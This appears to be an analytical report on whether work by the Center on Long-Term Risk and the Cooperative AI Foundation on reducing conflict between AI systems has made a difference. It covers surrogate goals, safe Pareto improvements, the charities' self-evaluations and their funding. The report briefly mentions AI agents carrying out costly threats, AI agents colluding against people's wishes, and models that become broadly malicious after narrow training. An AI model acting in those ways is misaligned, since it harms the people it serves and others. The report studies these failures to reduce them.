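# Has work on reducing AI conflict made a difference so far?

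## What work is being assessed, and what would count as a difference?

Conflict-reduction work is research, funding and advocacy that aims to make AI conflict less likely or less harmful. AI conflict means destructive interaction between AI systems, or between the people, firms and states they serve, such as threats that are carried out, escalation and failed bargaining. Two charities have been involved throughout the history of this work. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), in London, researches AI conflict and s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) funds research and brings researchers together in cooperative AI, the field that studies how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people.

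Both charities worry mainly about AI systems more powerful than the present ones, so nobody can judge them by counting the conflicts they have prevented. An assessor has to look instead at whether their ideas changed what researchers study, what companies build or what governments ask for. Even a clear change is weak evidence by itself that the work made a difference, because it might have happened anyway. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work.

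### How two capable agents end up in a fight

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, use a small example. Bob hands some of his business decisions to an AI agent. Alice, whom we can take to be another AI system acting for a rival firm, announces that unless Bob leaves the local market she will spend $100 on advertisements against his business. Bob's agent may give in, and Bob loses the market. Or it may refuse, and if Alice then keeps her word she is $100 poorer, Bob's business suffers, and he is still in the market. Both sides would rather have reached that same end without the advertisements. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), this is what makes a conflict "costly": some other outcome exists that every agent involved prefers. (AGI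 is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.)

This can happen even when both agents are rational. Alice has a reason to follow through on her threat, because nobody will believe her next one if she is known for bluffing. Bob's agent has a reason to refuse, because a reputation for paying attracts more threats. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) borrows a related account of war from the political scientist James Fearon, in which rational states may fight because they cannot credibly promise to honour a settlement, or because each has private information about its strength and a motive to misrepresent it.

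Clifton expects AI to change the problem, since AI systems may be able to bind themselves, modify themselves and model each other in ways that people cannot. These abilities could help, but they could also set off a commitment race. In the game of Chicken, with Clifton's payoffs, a driver who swerves alone gets −1 while the other gets 1, and if neither swerves both get −10. Each driver does best by visibly throwing out the steering wheel before the other does, but if both do it at once they crash.

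Agents can fail in this way without any threat. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants negotiating a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, slot 2 is the reverse, slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and not meeting is worth 0 to each. If each assistant is confident enough that the other will yield, each insists on its own principal's favourite slot, and the meeting never happens. This can happen even when the assistants can read each other's code.

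### What the proposals would do about it

A surrogate goal is a harmless goal that a principal gives to an AI agent so that others threaten that goal instead of what the principal values. For example, Bob tells his agent to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as Alice spending $100 on attack advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn her own money. The threat costs her the same and has the same chance of working, but if the agent refuses and she follows through, Bob loses nothing. The agent "cares" about the burning money only in the sense that it makes the same choices to prevent the burning as it would to prevent the advertisements.

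The proposal predates that paper. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* imagined an Alice who fears death threats and so comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82cm across. Baumann chose an odd goal deliberately, because a goal that never comes up in ordinary life does not distort ordinary behaviour. Baumann also acknowledged problems that the method leaves unsolved. Alice still hands over her money when a threat works, and the threatener has to believe that the new goal is real. The goal should also make threats neither more nor less attractive than before, because threateners might punish a move that hurts them by targeting what Alice originally valued.

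Oesterheld and colleagues tested the idea on language models using 101 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary threat with an equally expensive surrogate threat. In the method with the fewest side effects, the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary threat it stood for, and answered the translation in a fresh context. A plain instruction in the prompt did much worse at making the model respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. Their fine-tuning runs used GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026.

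Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties who would by default go to war over a territory but instead tell their delegates to accept a lottery whose odds match each side's chance of winning the war. Clifton works out the payoffs for a similar case. If the territory is worth *d* to each side, side A would win with probability *p*, and each side loses *c* by fighting, then war is worth *pd − c* to A and *(1 − p)d − c* to B, while the lottery is worth *pd* to A and *(1 − p)d* to B. Each side gains *c* from the lottery, provided that both trust the same estimate of *p*.

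Often they will not. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, start from this difficulty: parties who are able to sign binding agreements may still reject every particular deal, because they disagree about what would happen without one. If each driver in Chicken expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss. Their remedy keeps the contest as it is and improves its possible endings. The players sign a binding agreement and then choose token moves, which the agreement converts into real moves and payments. In one of their examples the payoffs, with player 1's first, come out like this:

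| Moves | Original game | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This preserves the structure of the players' incentives, so each should choose as before and expect the other to do the same, and neither is worse off whatever the outcome. The extra value comes from another move, Concede, which player 2 would never choose unprompted. It gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing, and player 1 then gives player 2 part of the 8. If both players choose Dare, the result is now a lottery between crashing and swerving, which with these numbers still ends in a crash five times in twelve. All of this assumes that both players can make binding joint commitments.

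Cooperative AI covers much more than threats. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines it as AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, and sorts the abilities this requires into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Its examples range from cars merging into traffic to preparing for pandemics. Growth in cooperative AI is therefore weak evidence of growth in conflict-reduction work, and an assessor has to count the two separately.

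### A short history

CLR began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute, according to *Center on Long-Term Risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The organisation's blog published Baumann's post on surrogate goals in February 2018. Jesse Clifton's research agenda on cooperation and conflict followed in January 2020 according to its own page, or at the end of 2019 according to the charity's review of 2020, as it appears on the forum page *Does the Center on Long-Term Risk get funding from the Long-Term Future Fund?* The institute took its present name on 6 March 2020. Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that the organisation now focused on building a research community around s-risks, had moved to London and had hired Clifton as research director, and that its staff found the old name "confusing and grandiose".

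Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues released *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* on 15 December 2020. They worked at DeepMind and at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and they date their first draft to August 2019, some months before CLR published its agenda. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) came out of this second line of work. According to CAIF's record from the time, a commentary in *Nature* announced the charity on 4 May 2021, with an initial commitment of $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit.

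In February 2025 CAIF published its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025). It divides failures among groups of AI systems into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people would prefer that they did not.

Both charities have since turned towards AI companies, in different ways. Staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk reported in *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) that they had started drafting policies to propose to companies, to make very powerful AI systems more likely to use SPIs. The Cooperative AI Foundation launched a joint funding call in June 2026 with Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA.

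### From activity to outcome

A charity's work can make the world safer through a series of steps: the charity does the work, people notice it, someone uses it, a decision changes, and the outcome changes as a result. A claim of influence is justified only up to the last step for which there is evidence.

Activity is what the group does itself, such as Baumann's blog post or the 101 test scenarios. Attention means that people outside the group noticed. Publication does not guarantee attention. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2022 essays on AGI conflict appeared on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, which many AI safety researchers read, but its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* acknowledged that the essays "didn't get much engagement".

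An idea has been taken up only if somebody outside the group that produced it uses it, and that is hard to establish. Nathaniel Sauerberg, at the University of Texas at Austin, proves new theorems about SPIs, but his co-author is Caspar Oesterheld, whom Baumann thanked for first raising surrogate goals with him. The language-model experiments are even weaker evidence of uptake, because their authors include Clifton and Maxime Riché, who were both members of CLR's conflict group in 2022. These papers show that people are still working on the idea and that new people are joining them, but not that outsiders took it up without prompting.

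A decision would have changed if a company trained a model to use SPIs because of CLR's proposals. Drafts of those proposals count only as activity. The Swiss nonprofit's choice to fund CAIF is an existing example of a changed decision. An example of a changed outcome has to be hypothetical. Two powerful systems would reach an impasse and one would carry out its threat, but the damage would fall on a surrogate goal instead of on people.

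There is less evidence for the later links in the chain partly because they take time. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025), staff explained that they reported mostly on activities because many grants were for unfinished projects. That is a fair explanation, but a long list of grants and events cannot replace evidence about decisions.

### Two counterfactual questions

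One question is whether somebody else would have done the work anyway. For cooperative AI in general, this seems fairly likely. Dafoe and colleagues trace research on interacting agents back to the 1970s and cite Sarit Kraus, who argued in 1997 for studying cooperation between agents whose interests partly conflict. Their first draft predates CLR's published agenda, though we can't tell from the dates whether the two groups had already talked.

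Surrogate goals seem more confined to a small group, and Clifton called them "little-discussed" in 2020. But Baumann pointed out that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had introduced the same idea in his own post, and that Stuart Armstrong had proposed a variant. If others would have reached the idea three years later, the work still brought it forward by three years, and how much that matters depends on what gets built in the meantime.

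The other question is whether advanced AI systems would have avoided conflict anyway. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) sets out conditions that must hold for conflict-specific research to matter. First, AGIs must sometimes fail to avoid conflict on their own, even though it wastes resources. Second, "intent alignment", meaning that AI systems try to do what their overseers want, must be either insufficient to prevent conflict that the overseers would reject on reflection, or unnecessary for reducing it. If intent alignment were both sufficient and necessary, ordinary alignment research would make conflict-specific research redundant. The paper also mentions the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", Allan Dafoe's phrase for the possibility that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with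 each other.

These questions can have different answers. A theorem that nobody else would have proved makes little difference if AGIs work out bargaining for themselves. A field may address a deadly problem, but its founders added little if it would have arisen without them. Work can also backfire by making conflict more likely or worse. Dafoe and colleagues warned that some cooperative abilities are closely related to coercive ones, and CLR spent part of 2025 working out when efforts to promote SPIs might undermine them.

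### When to credit the work

Attribution is the case that a particular piece of work caused a particular change. Four tests apply to any such claim:

- Timing. The work came before the decision, and early enough to affect it.
- A traceable route. Somebody can name the document, person or meeting that carried the idea from its producers to the adopter.
- Acknowledgement by the adopter. The people who made the change credit the work, and their account does not simply repeat the producers' own.
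- Rival causes. Other plausible explanations are weaker, or at least leave something for the work to explain.

The founding of CAIF is fairly good evidence that this work made a difference, because the route from paper to foundation is clear. CAIF was announced less than five months after *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, and GovAI's web page about the paper says that it "resulted in the creation of a $15 million foundation". However, this acknowledgement comes from lead author Allan Dafoe's own institution, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), rather than from the funder, whose statement endorses CAIF's mission but does not mention the paper.

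A case from CLR's 2025 review is less clear. CLR researchers led work on inoculation prompting, a training technique for steering how a model generalises from what it learns, and they credit "concurrent and follow-up work by Anthropic" with showing that it also prevents some bad behaviour. The finished paper could have influenced the follow-up work but not the concurrent work, and the phrase doesn't separate the two.

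A citation usually shows that the cited work came first, but often doesn't show that it influenced the later work. Hammond and colleagues write that aligning each AI agent with its own user does not prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge, and they cite five works for this, including *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Removing any one of the five would leave the claim intact. A citation counts for more when the later authors use a method, definition or result that they would otherwise have lacked. Affiliations need the same caution. The authors of Hammond and colleagues' report include staff of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but a note on its title page states that authorship does not imply endorsement by anyone's employer.

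Meetings are one way research could influence other organisations, but a record of a meeting doesn't show that it did. CLR's 2022 review mentions fruitful conversations about its research with people at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, but doesn't mention anything either organisation did differently afterwards.

A policy can resemble what researchers proposed without having been influenced by them. If a company starts testing how its models respond to threats from other models, it is doing what CLR wanted earlier, but it may be reacting to trouble its own agents got into. Such alternative causes became easier to find in 2026. On 26 August, for example, CAIF itself published a post titled *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Without an acknowledgement or a known route by which CLR's work might have reached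 the company, we can't tell from the resemblance whether CLR influenced the policy.

These tests are hard for private advice to pass, and CLR gives a good deal of it. Its staff wrote in 2022 that they had not shared most of that year's research with its target audiences, and that much of it would go directly to outside stakeholders in summary form. In 2025 they said that much of their research on when to intervene was still not public. A search of public documents could entirely miss the influence of such work, so failing to find evidence doesn't show that the work had no effect. It tells us most where a change would have left a public record, such as a law or a company's published safety policy.

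## What do the organisations and their outside reviewers say has been achieved?

CLR gives much of its advice in private, so its own staff are best placed to say what that advice has achieved. They have been unusually open about how little impact they can demonstrate. CLR has published a review of its work almost every year since 2019. CAIF reports on its own work in the annual filings that British law requires of charities and in a 2025 Impact Report. A few outsiders have also assessed the organisations' work, mostly in a sentence or two.

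### CLR's questions to itself

In *Our plans for 2020* (2019), the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) adopted four "deliberately vague performance questions". Was CLR building the capacity to have an outsized influence on research and on the people shaping the future? Had its work produced research progress that helps to reduce s-risks? Had the research reached its target audience, and had that audience engaged with it? Was the organisation healthy? CLR modelled this approach on how GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities to donors, reviews itself, not on the numerical estimates GiveWell uses to compare charities.

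Vague questions like these suit a group that doesn't yet know what success will look like, but they make it easy to report success. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, staff put the questions to the team and wrote an overall assessment from the replies. Their main example of research progress was the idea that AI developers might make bargaining failures less likely by coordinating on certain features of their systems. This is progress in understanding, and it would reduce s-risks only if developers then coordinated in this way. The staff also said that the year's successes were in long-term capacity and internal research, not in public dissemination.

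They also saw the weakness of marking their own work, and planned to ask outside experts about the quality and impact of research by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), through surveys, interviews and close assessments of particular outputs. This would probably have produced better evidence than anything CLR has published since, but it didn't happen. In CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, staff reported that they still did no systematic evaluation of the research, "especially from external peers", because they had lacked the capacity and CLR's idiosyncratic priorities made it hard to do. Senior staff wrote that year's assessments. The question they asked about the research had also become easier to satisfy. In 2019 it was whether progress helped to reduce s-risks, and by 2021 it was whether progress was "relevant".

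CLR staff wrote that their best candidate interventions were either indirect, such as doing more research or building capacity, or "non-robust", meaning that they needed more research before anyone tried them. One of the posts CLR listed among the year's outputs, by Vojta Kovařík, set out formal objections to surrogate goals. By its own account, then, CLR had no finished proposal for companies to adopt or reject up to early 2022, which matters for any later judgement of its influence.

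By the time of its 2022 review, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was getting outside feedback by submitting papers to journals and conferences and sending drafts to outside researchers. AAAI, a large AI conference, accepted a paper by DiGiovanni and Clifton on commitment games, which is decent evidence that the mathematics is sound. But conference referees do not assess whether a theorem will make conflict between AI systems less likely. Readers of the drafts could assess that, but CLR chose them and published only a summary of their advice, which either encouraged its existing work or led it to shift attention to new areas. The most specific outside praise in the review was for work only loosely connected with AI conflict. S. Jay Olson, who studies how alien civilisations spread, called Tristan Cook's model of that process "fascinating and complete".

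In 2022, CLR staff graded the conflict group's progress as "significant", the other researchers' progress as "moderate" and community growth as "modest". These grades at least allow comparison between parts of CLR, though the people who did the work assigned them. CLR then dropped the guiding questions. Clifton, by then its executive director, reviewed 2023 without an evaluation section, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's review of 2025 has none either. The 2025 review does report one kind of outside response, follow-up research by OpenAI, Anthropic and others on a paper that CLR staff helped to write. That paper was about models that become broadly malicious after narrow training, not about bargaining or threats.

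### From "non-robust" to a research agenda

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has changed its view of its own ideas since 2021. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) includes an advertisement for a training course, in which staff call safe Pareto improvements "one of the most robust levers against catastrophic AI conflict". This may not contradict the earlier view, because an idea can be robust even if every known way of promoting it is risky, and CLR spent part of 2025 studying that risk.

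The update also reports outside feedback on the idea. At the end of 2025, CLR had planned to turn its draft proposals into "fully fleshed-out, concrete, practical asks" for AI companies during 2026. At a workshop on the proposals in February, participants from outside CLR stressed that the concepts needed more clarification and that somebody should first test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. CLR built this into a research agenda that it published in April, with three streams: evaluating models, clarifying the concepts, and automating some of the research. By the summer it had posted a brief report on whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs later. Staff added that their "very limited capacity" was holding up progress.

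This is the best available record of outside judgement changing CLR's course. It is also evidence against a large effect on companies so far, because the experts' advice moved the work back towards research just when CLR had hoped to start making requests. It is a sign of CLR's good judgement, but not yet of its influence.

CLR's strongest claim to have changed somebody's decision is in its 2021 review, where staff wrote that the Swiss nonprofit behind CAIF funded it "based in part on our recommendations", and that three CLR staff then formed a transition team to set the charity up. This complicates the story that the foundation grew out of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. The two accounts can both be true, since the paper could have supplied the idea while CLR persuaded the funder, but then neither would be solely responsible. CLR is also the only source for its account. Staff were otherwise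 "ambivalent" about their advice to the funder. They were satisfied with the size and rigour of their recommendations, but said that they usually looked at opportunities they had heard of through their existing network and had failed to investigate whole areas systematically.

### Research that outsiders cannot read

Part of the gap in the public record is deliberate. In a footnote to the 2022 review, the Center on Long-Term Risk said that it thinks drawing more attention to s-risks could be harmful, so it leaves much of its research unpublished, which makes an informative public review difficult. It did not explain the harm there, but a natural guess is that a detailed account of the worst threats could help someone who wanted to make them.

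The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had also shown restraint earlier, for different reasons, when it worked with Nick Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy, on guidelines for discussing astronomical stakes in 2019. CLR's own version advised writers to be nuanced about pessimistic views of the long-term future and to focus on practical questions where possible. CLR said this would help ensure that people who came to care about s-risks through its writing shared its commitment against violence. It also expected the guidelines to raise interest in s-risks among major funders. Its caution about publicity served its own interests as well as the public's, but that is no reason to think the caution was insincere.

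Some of the research is unpublished because of a backlog in writing it up, rather than caution. In 2019 staff said they had fallen short of their goals for written output, including output meant only for peers. In 2022 two researchers, Emery Cooper and Daniel Kokotajlo, had many ideas they had not yet written up, and staff admitted they had been less successful at writing up ideas than they would have liked. At the end of 2023 Clifton wrote that most of the year's work on commitment races and SPIs was not public and that CLR had accumulated "a lot of research debt". Outsiders cannot tell whether unpublished research is excellent, mistaken or half-finished.

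Because some of CLR's work is unpublished, its public record understates how much it has thought about AI conflict. The record could also overstate or understate the quality of that thinking, depending on whether the unpublished work is better or worse than the published work, and people outside CLR can't tell which. The unpublished work may have had influence, but that possibility alone isn't evidence that it did.

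Secrecy prevents a public review of CLR's sensitive work, but a few experts could read a sample in confidence and publish a verdict without the details. CLR proposed something close to this in 2020 and said it didn't go ahead because it lacked capacity. It has already shared some internal work with selected outsiders, circulating nine articles and working papers to workshop participants in 2019 and sharing documents with individual researchers in 2022.

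### What CAIF measures

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has no similar reason to say little, and it reports many things that can be counted. According to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023), the charity judged its success in 2023 mainly by whether it completed its activities, which the trustees called appropriate for a new organisation in a young field. They listed ten activities, including a retreat, a summer school and several hires, and marked seven complete, two in progress and one on hold. They also said that CAIF had begun to refine its theory of change (its account of how its activities are supposed to lead to the results it wants), which would be the basis for measuring outcomes and impact from 2024 onwards.

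The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) gave much the same reasoning a year later. The trustees still reported mainly on short-term execution because, they explained, most of the impacts they aimed for would take years. They promised that the forthcoming Impact Report would begin to track results against expectations from year to year.

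The report appeared in March 2025 and covers the period from the founding of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) to the end of 2024. It deals mostly with activities, as CAIF acknowledged in its announcement. In that announcement, Cecilia Elena Tilli, then CAIF's associate director for research and grants, highlighted the numbers of fellows, applicants and contest entries, the value of grants, and participants' survey responses. For example, 74% of summer-school attendees said they felt more motivated to pursue careers in cooperative AI. She also mentioned "many early indications" that the work was promising, but the evidence given for this in the announcement also consists of activity and participants' impressions.

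There seems to have been no second edition. The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of blog posts runs to 9 September 2026 and includes the launch of the first report but not of a second. The trustees had wanted the first report to begin showing change from year to year, which a single report cannot do.

In the 2024 filing, the trustees also claim a result beyond CAIF's own activities. CAIF took part in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the trustees say that later drafts incorporated a majority of its additions on multi-agent risks. They marked the aim of establishing the relevance of those risks within the process as "complete". This is the most useful part of CAIF's self-assessment because, unlike a survey of attendees, it concerns a decision by people outside the charity, and anyone can check it against the drafts.

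Auditors and trustees check CAIF's reports before publication, but neither group is well placed to test its impact. The auditors examine the accounts. The trustees can question the staff freely, but they are responsible for the charity whose success they describe. In 2024 they included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and the chair, Allan Dafoe, who had joined Google DeepMind. Few people could know better whether cooperative AI research had changed anything inside a large AI company, yet the trustees list no such change among the year's main achievements. That is weak evidence that there was nothing big to report, though companies also have reasons to keep quiet.

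### Testimonials and independent reviews

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) ended its 2022 fundraising appeal with four testimonials, the first from Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares was glad that somebody was doing CLR's job and thought that nobody else was even trying to do it. He thought CLR had "occasionally" made "small amounts of legible-to-me progress", and he considered any progress in such a domain laudable. He would have endorsed CLR more warmly if it had spent less effort on what seemed to him obvious dead ends.

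Soares's endorsement is more credible for including so much criticism. CLR had every reason to print only praise, and Soares had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults. If he is right that nobody else was trying, whatever CLR achieved probably would not have happened without it. But he thought it had achieved little that was "legible-to-me", a qualifier that matters because CLR keeps much of its work private. He did not say which lines of research he considered dead ends, so the remark can't be held against surrogate goals in particular.

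The other three testimonials are warmer and come from people closer to CLR. Kokotajlo, who had been a lead researcher there until that year, said that the best thinking about s-risks and AI cooperation happened at CLR. Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, said he had learnt a lot from its research. Michael Aird, a former summer fellow, gave the most concrete example. He had drawn on the way CLR ran its fellowship when he helped to design another one. Aird himself credits CLR and says how it influenced him, but he adopted a way of running a programme, not an idea about AI conflict.

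Reviews by people whom the charity did not choose are rarer. A writer known as Larks used to publish a yearly review of AI alignment research that also compared charities for donors. The series seems to have stopped after the 2021 edition. In the comments on *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (Eevee🔹, 2023), a reader offered to pay for editions covering 2022 and 2023. ("Longtermist" projects aim to improve the far future.) Larks replied that the work had become huge and somewhat painful, and that it was never clear how many people it helped. Some donors said it had helped them, sometimes years later. A reviewer who works from the literature has no stake in a charity's fundraising but sees only what the charity publishes, which in some years was a small part of CLR's work.

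In 2021, Nuño Sempere tried to find out whether numerical estimates would give better evaluations. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, he listed the questions needed to estimate each organisation's impact and answered them tentatively. He did not reach numerical estimates that could rank the organisations, and he warned readers not to rely on the results for real decisions. He mostly left out organisations that Larks already covered, so the two reviewers seldom checked each other's verdicts. CAIF had only just been founded and had no record to assess.

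Sempere's entry on a different charity shows what CLR and CAIF miss by having no such reviewer. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters researches how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war. Its own model gave about 95% confidence that an extra donation to its cause would do more good than one to reducing AI risk. Sempere replaced some inputs he disagreed with and got about 50%. He could do this because the charity had published its model. The annual reviews by CLR and CAIF contain no estimate of their impact that an outsider could rerun.

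For his entry on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in Cambridge, he skimmed its researchers' past work and judged about five of them to be aligned with his priorities, four uncertain and fourteen "unaligned or unproductive". Commenters called this almost unfairly subjective. Even independent reviewers judge a charity by their own values, and this would particularly affect reviews of CLR because of its concern with s-risks.

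### Why there is no standing evaluator

The people who answered Eevee🔹 gave several reasons. Ozzie Gooen pointed out that GiveWell serves many small donors, while a very few funders supply most of the money for longtermist work and can make their own inquiries. Those funders had shown little interest in paying for evaluation, and most people capable of doing it preferred to make grants or work in the field directly. Gooen added that the field is friendly, so candid criticism is scarce. Joel Becker, who had taken early steps towards an evaluator, said the obstacle was a lack of interest from funders. Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, said he would love to fund such a project if somebody could do it well.

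Others thought the work itself is hard to evaluate. A commenter called Jason suggested that evaluators do best when charities are established, programmes are stable, the field moves slowly, and the groups they recommend would otherwise be short of money. AI conflict research meets few of these conditions. CLR has changed its leaders, research agendas and main proposals within a few years, so a careful review could soon be out of date.

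Larsen replied by trying the arithmetic anyway, in "microdooms", or millionths of the probability of an AI catastrophe. If a campaign has a 4% chance of getting a law on large AI training runs passed, and the law would cut the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, the campaign is worth 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 400 microdooms. To estimate the value of a year of alignment research by an average participant in a training programme, he assumed that 3,000 person-years had so far solved 1% of the problem, and that a full solution would be half of what is needed. This gives 0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000, or fewer than two microdooms. He called both estimates terrible, but thought they were better than nothing and that ten hours' work on each could narrow them a good deal.

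An evaluator who did the same for CLR's work on SPIs would first need to estimate the probability that an AI company uses SPIs because of CLR, and how much this would lower the risk of catastrophic conflict. The probability is hard to guess while the proposals are unfinished, and the work could even backfire and raise the risk. Microdooms would also be the wrong unit, because they treat every catastrophe as equally bad, while CLR cares most about futures that it considers worse than extinction. Choosing a better unit would depend on ethical questions that donors disagree on, so two evaluators could agree on all the facts and still rank CLR differently.

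For now, the funders do most of the judging. They can ask to see confidential papers, and a grant partly reflects their judgment of the work, but outsiders rarely learn the reasons for it. The funders are also not very independent. The Swiss nonprofit that paid for CAIF also supported the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), while taking advice from CLR's staff on where to give. In the 2021 review, CLR warned that it might face serious difficulties without that support. CAIF has in turn helped to pay for CLR's research on what makes AI models spiteful, and Clifton became a CAIF trustee in June 2025, five months after stepping down as head of CLR. None of this is improper in a small field, but it means that one of these organisations backing another is not an independent assessment of its work.

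### Can such work be evaluated at all?

Both charities have argued that ordinary evaluation does not suit them. CLR says that its subject makes publicity risky and its priorities make outside review hard, and CAIF says that research and training take years to show results. A commenter in the discussion that Eevee🔹 started wrote that longtermist work has no concrete feedback loops, so any comparison would quietly assume the evaluator's worldview. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics early, thought this much too strong. He argued that although nobody can observe an extinction that did not happen, projects have earlier steps that give feedback. In his field, for example, a researcher can check how well a method finds known viruses in sequencing data.

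Kaufman is right about the earlier steps, and they are the part of the argument that matters for CLR and CAIF. His critic is right that success at an early step says little about the size of the final effect, but that is no reason to leave the early steps unmeasured. The simplest to check is whether an organisation did what it said it would. The two charities' own reviews allow some comparisons of this kind:

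| Plan | What followed |
|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk, 2019: reassess its long-term efforts on how to discuss s-risks at the end of 2020 | CLR postponed the reassessment to 2021, then extended its guidelines until at least the end of 2022 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020: release more public research in 2021 | CLR published twelve research reports |
| Clifton, 2023: draft a manual in 2024 to help overseers of advanced AI stop it from locking in catastrophic bargaining policies | In 2025 CLR reported summaries of earlier internal work on such a manual, for collaborators who study bargaining between agents that cannot affect one another |
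| Cooperative AI Foundation, 2023: commit up to £1.57 million in new research funding in 2024, if enough good proposals came in | CAIF awarded £657,000 in three grants |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, 2023: launch a major report on multi-agent risks | CAIF published it in February 2025 |

The record is mixed, and the missed targets have ordinary explanations. CAIF's plan depended on the quality of the proposals it received, and giving less money is better than funding weak proposals. CLR lost several staff in these years. A donor learns more from comparing plans with results than from the word "significant", but neither charity has regularly set out such comparisons.

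CAIF's argument from long horizons has also become harder to rely on, because CAIF now expects advanced AI agents to enter society much sooner than it once did. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), an advertisement for its first chief executive, reports this change and adds that the charity's activities, research priorities and even its understanding of cooperative AI "may need to evolve" if it is to have the impact it aims for. Job advertisements tend to promise change, so this is not an admission of failure. But an organisation that expects to have less time cannot wait as long to learn whether its programmes work. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced that Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK's AI Security Institute will take up the post in October 2026. Her duties include setting out a compelling theory of change, and CAIF had begun refining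 its theory of change in late 2023 so that it could start measuring its results.

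## Did funding and training create a field that would not otherwise exist?

Most of the money in this history came from the Swiss nonprofit that funded CAIF. It began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and, according to the EA Forum (2023), became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when its assets were around $200 million. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures. CAIF's records use all three names for this one funder.

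### Following the money

Besides the $15 million for CAIF, the funder made two other payments in 2021 partly on the advice of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). According to CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, it gave $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a new Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, and invested in Anthropic, then a new AI company.

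CAIF's grants page gives a different figure for the laboratory, $500,000, but both figures are correct. In its *Announcements*, CAIF called the $500,000 its first major grant and added that the Swiss funder would provide "another $3 million". The laboratory was therefore due $3.5 million, all of it originally from the same donor, because CAIF's grant also came from that donor's money. The $500,000 is already part of the $15 million, so adding it to the total would count it twice.

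The effect of the Anthropic investment is harder to assess. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry records stakes in the company's Series A and Series B, two early funding rounds. CLR did not say that the investment was meant to reduce AI conflict, and Anthropic could probably have found another investor. If the stake has grown in value, the funder, which gave around $30 million in 2025, has more to give away. That would be a real effect of CLR's advice, but a good investment adviser with no knowledge of AI conflict could have had the same effect.

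CAIF's accounts are easier to read. These figures come from the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, the British regulator's summary:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £2.42m | £1.97m | £2.37m |
| Spending | £0.09m | £2.35m | £1.73m |
| Grants to institutions (part of spending) | £0 | £1.80m | £0.75m |

The Cooperative AI Foundation reported £1,948,409 in donations in its 2023 filing, exactly what its funder paid that year. The funder's 2024 payment of $3.0 million also matches that year's donations after currency conversion. Both payments are part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. The £2.42 million the foundation received in 2022 may explain most of the gap between that commitment and the original $15 million.

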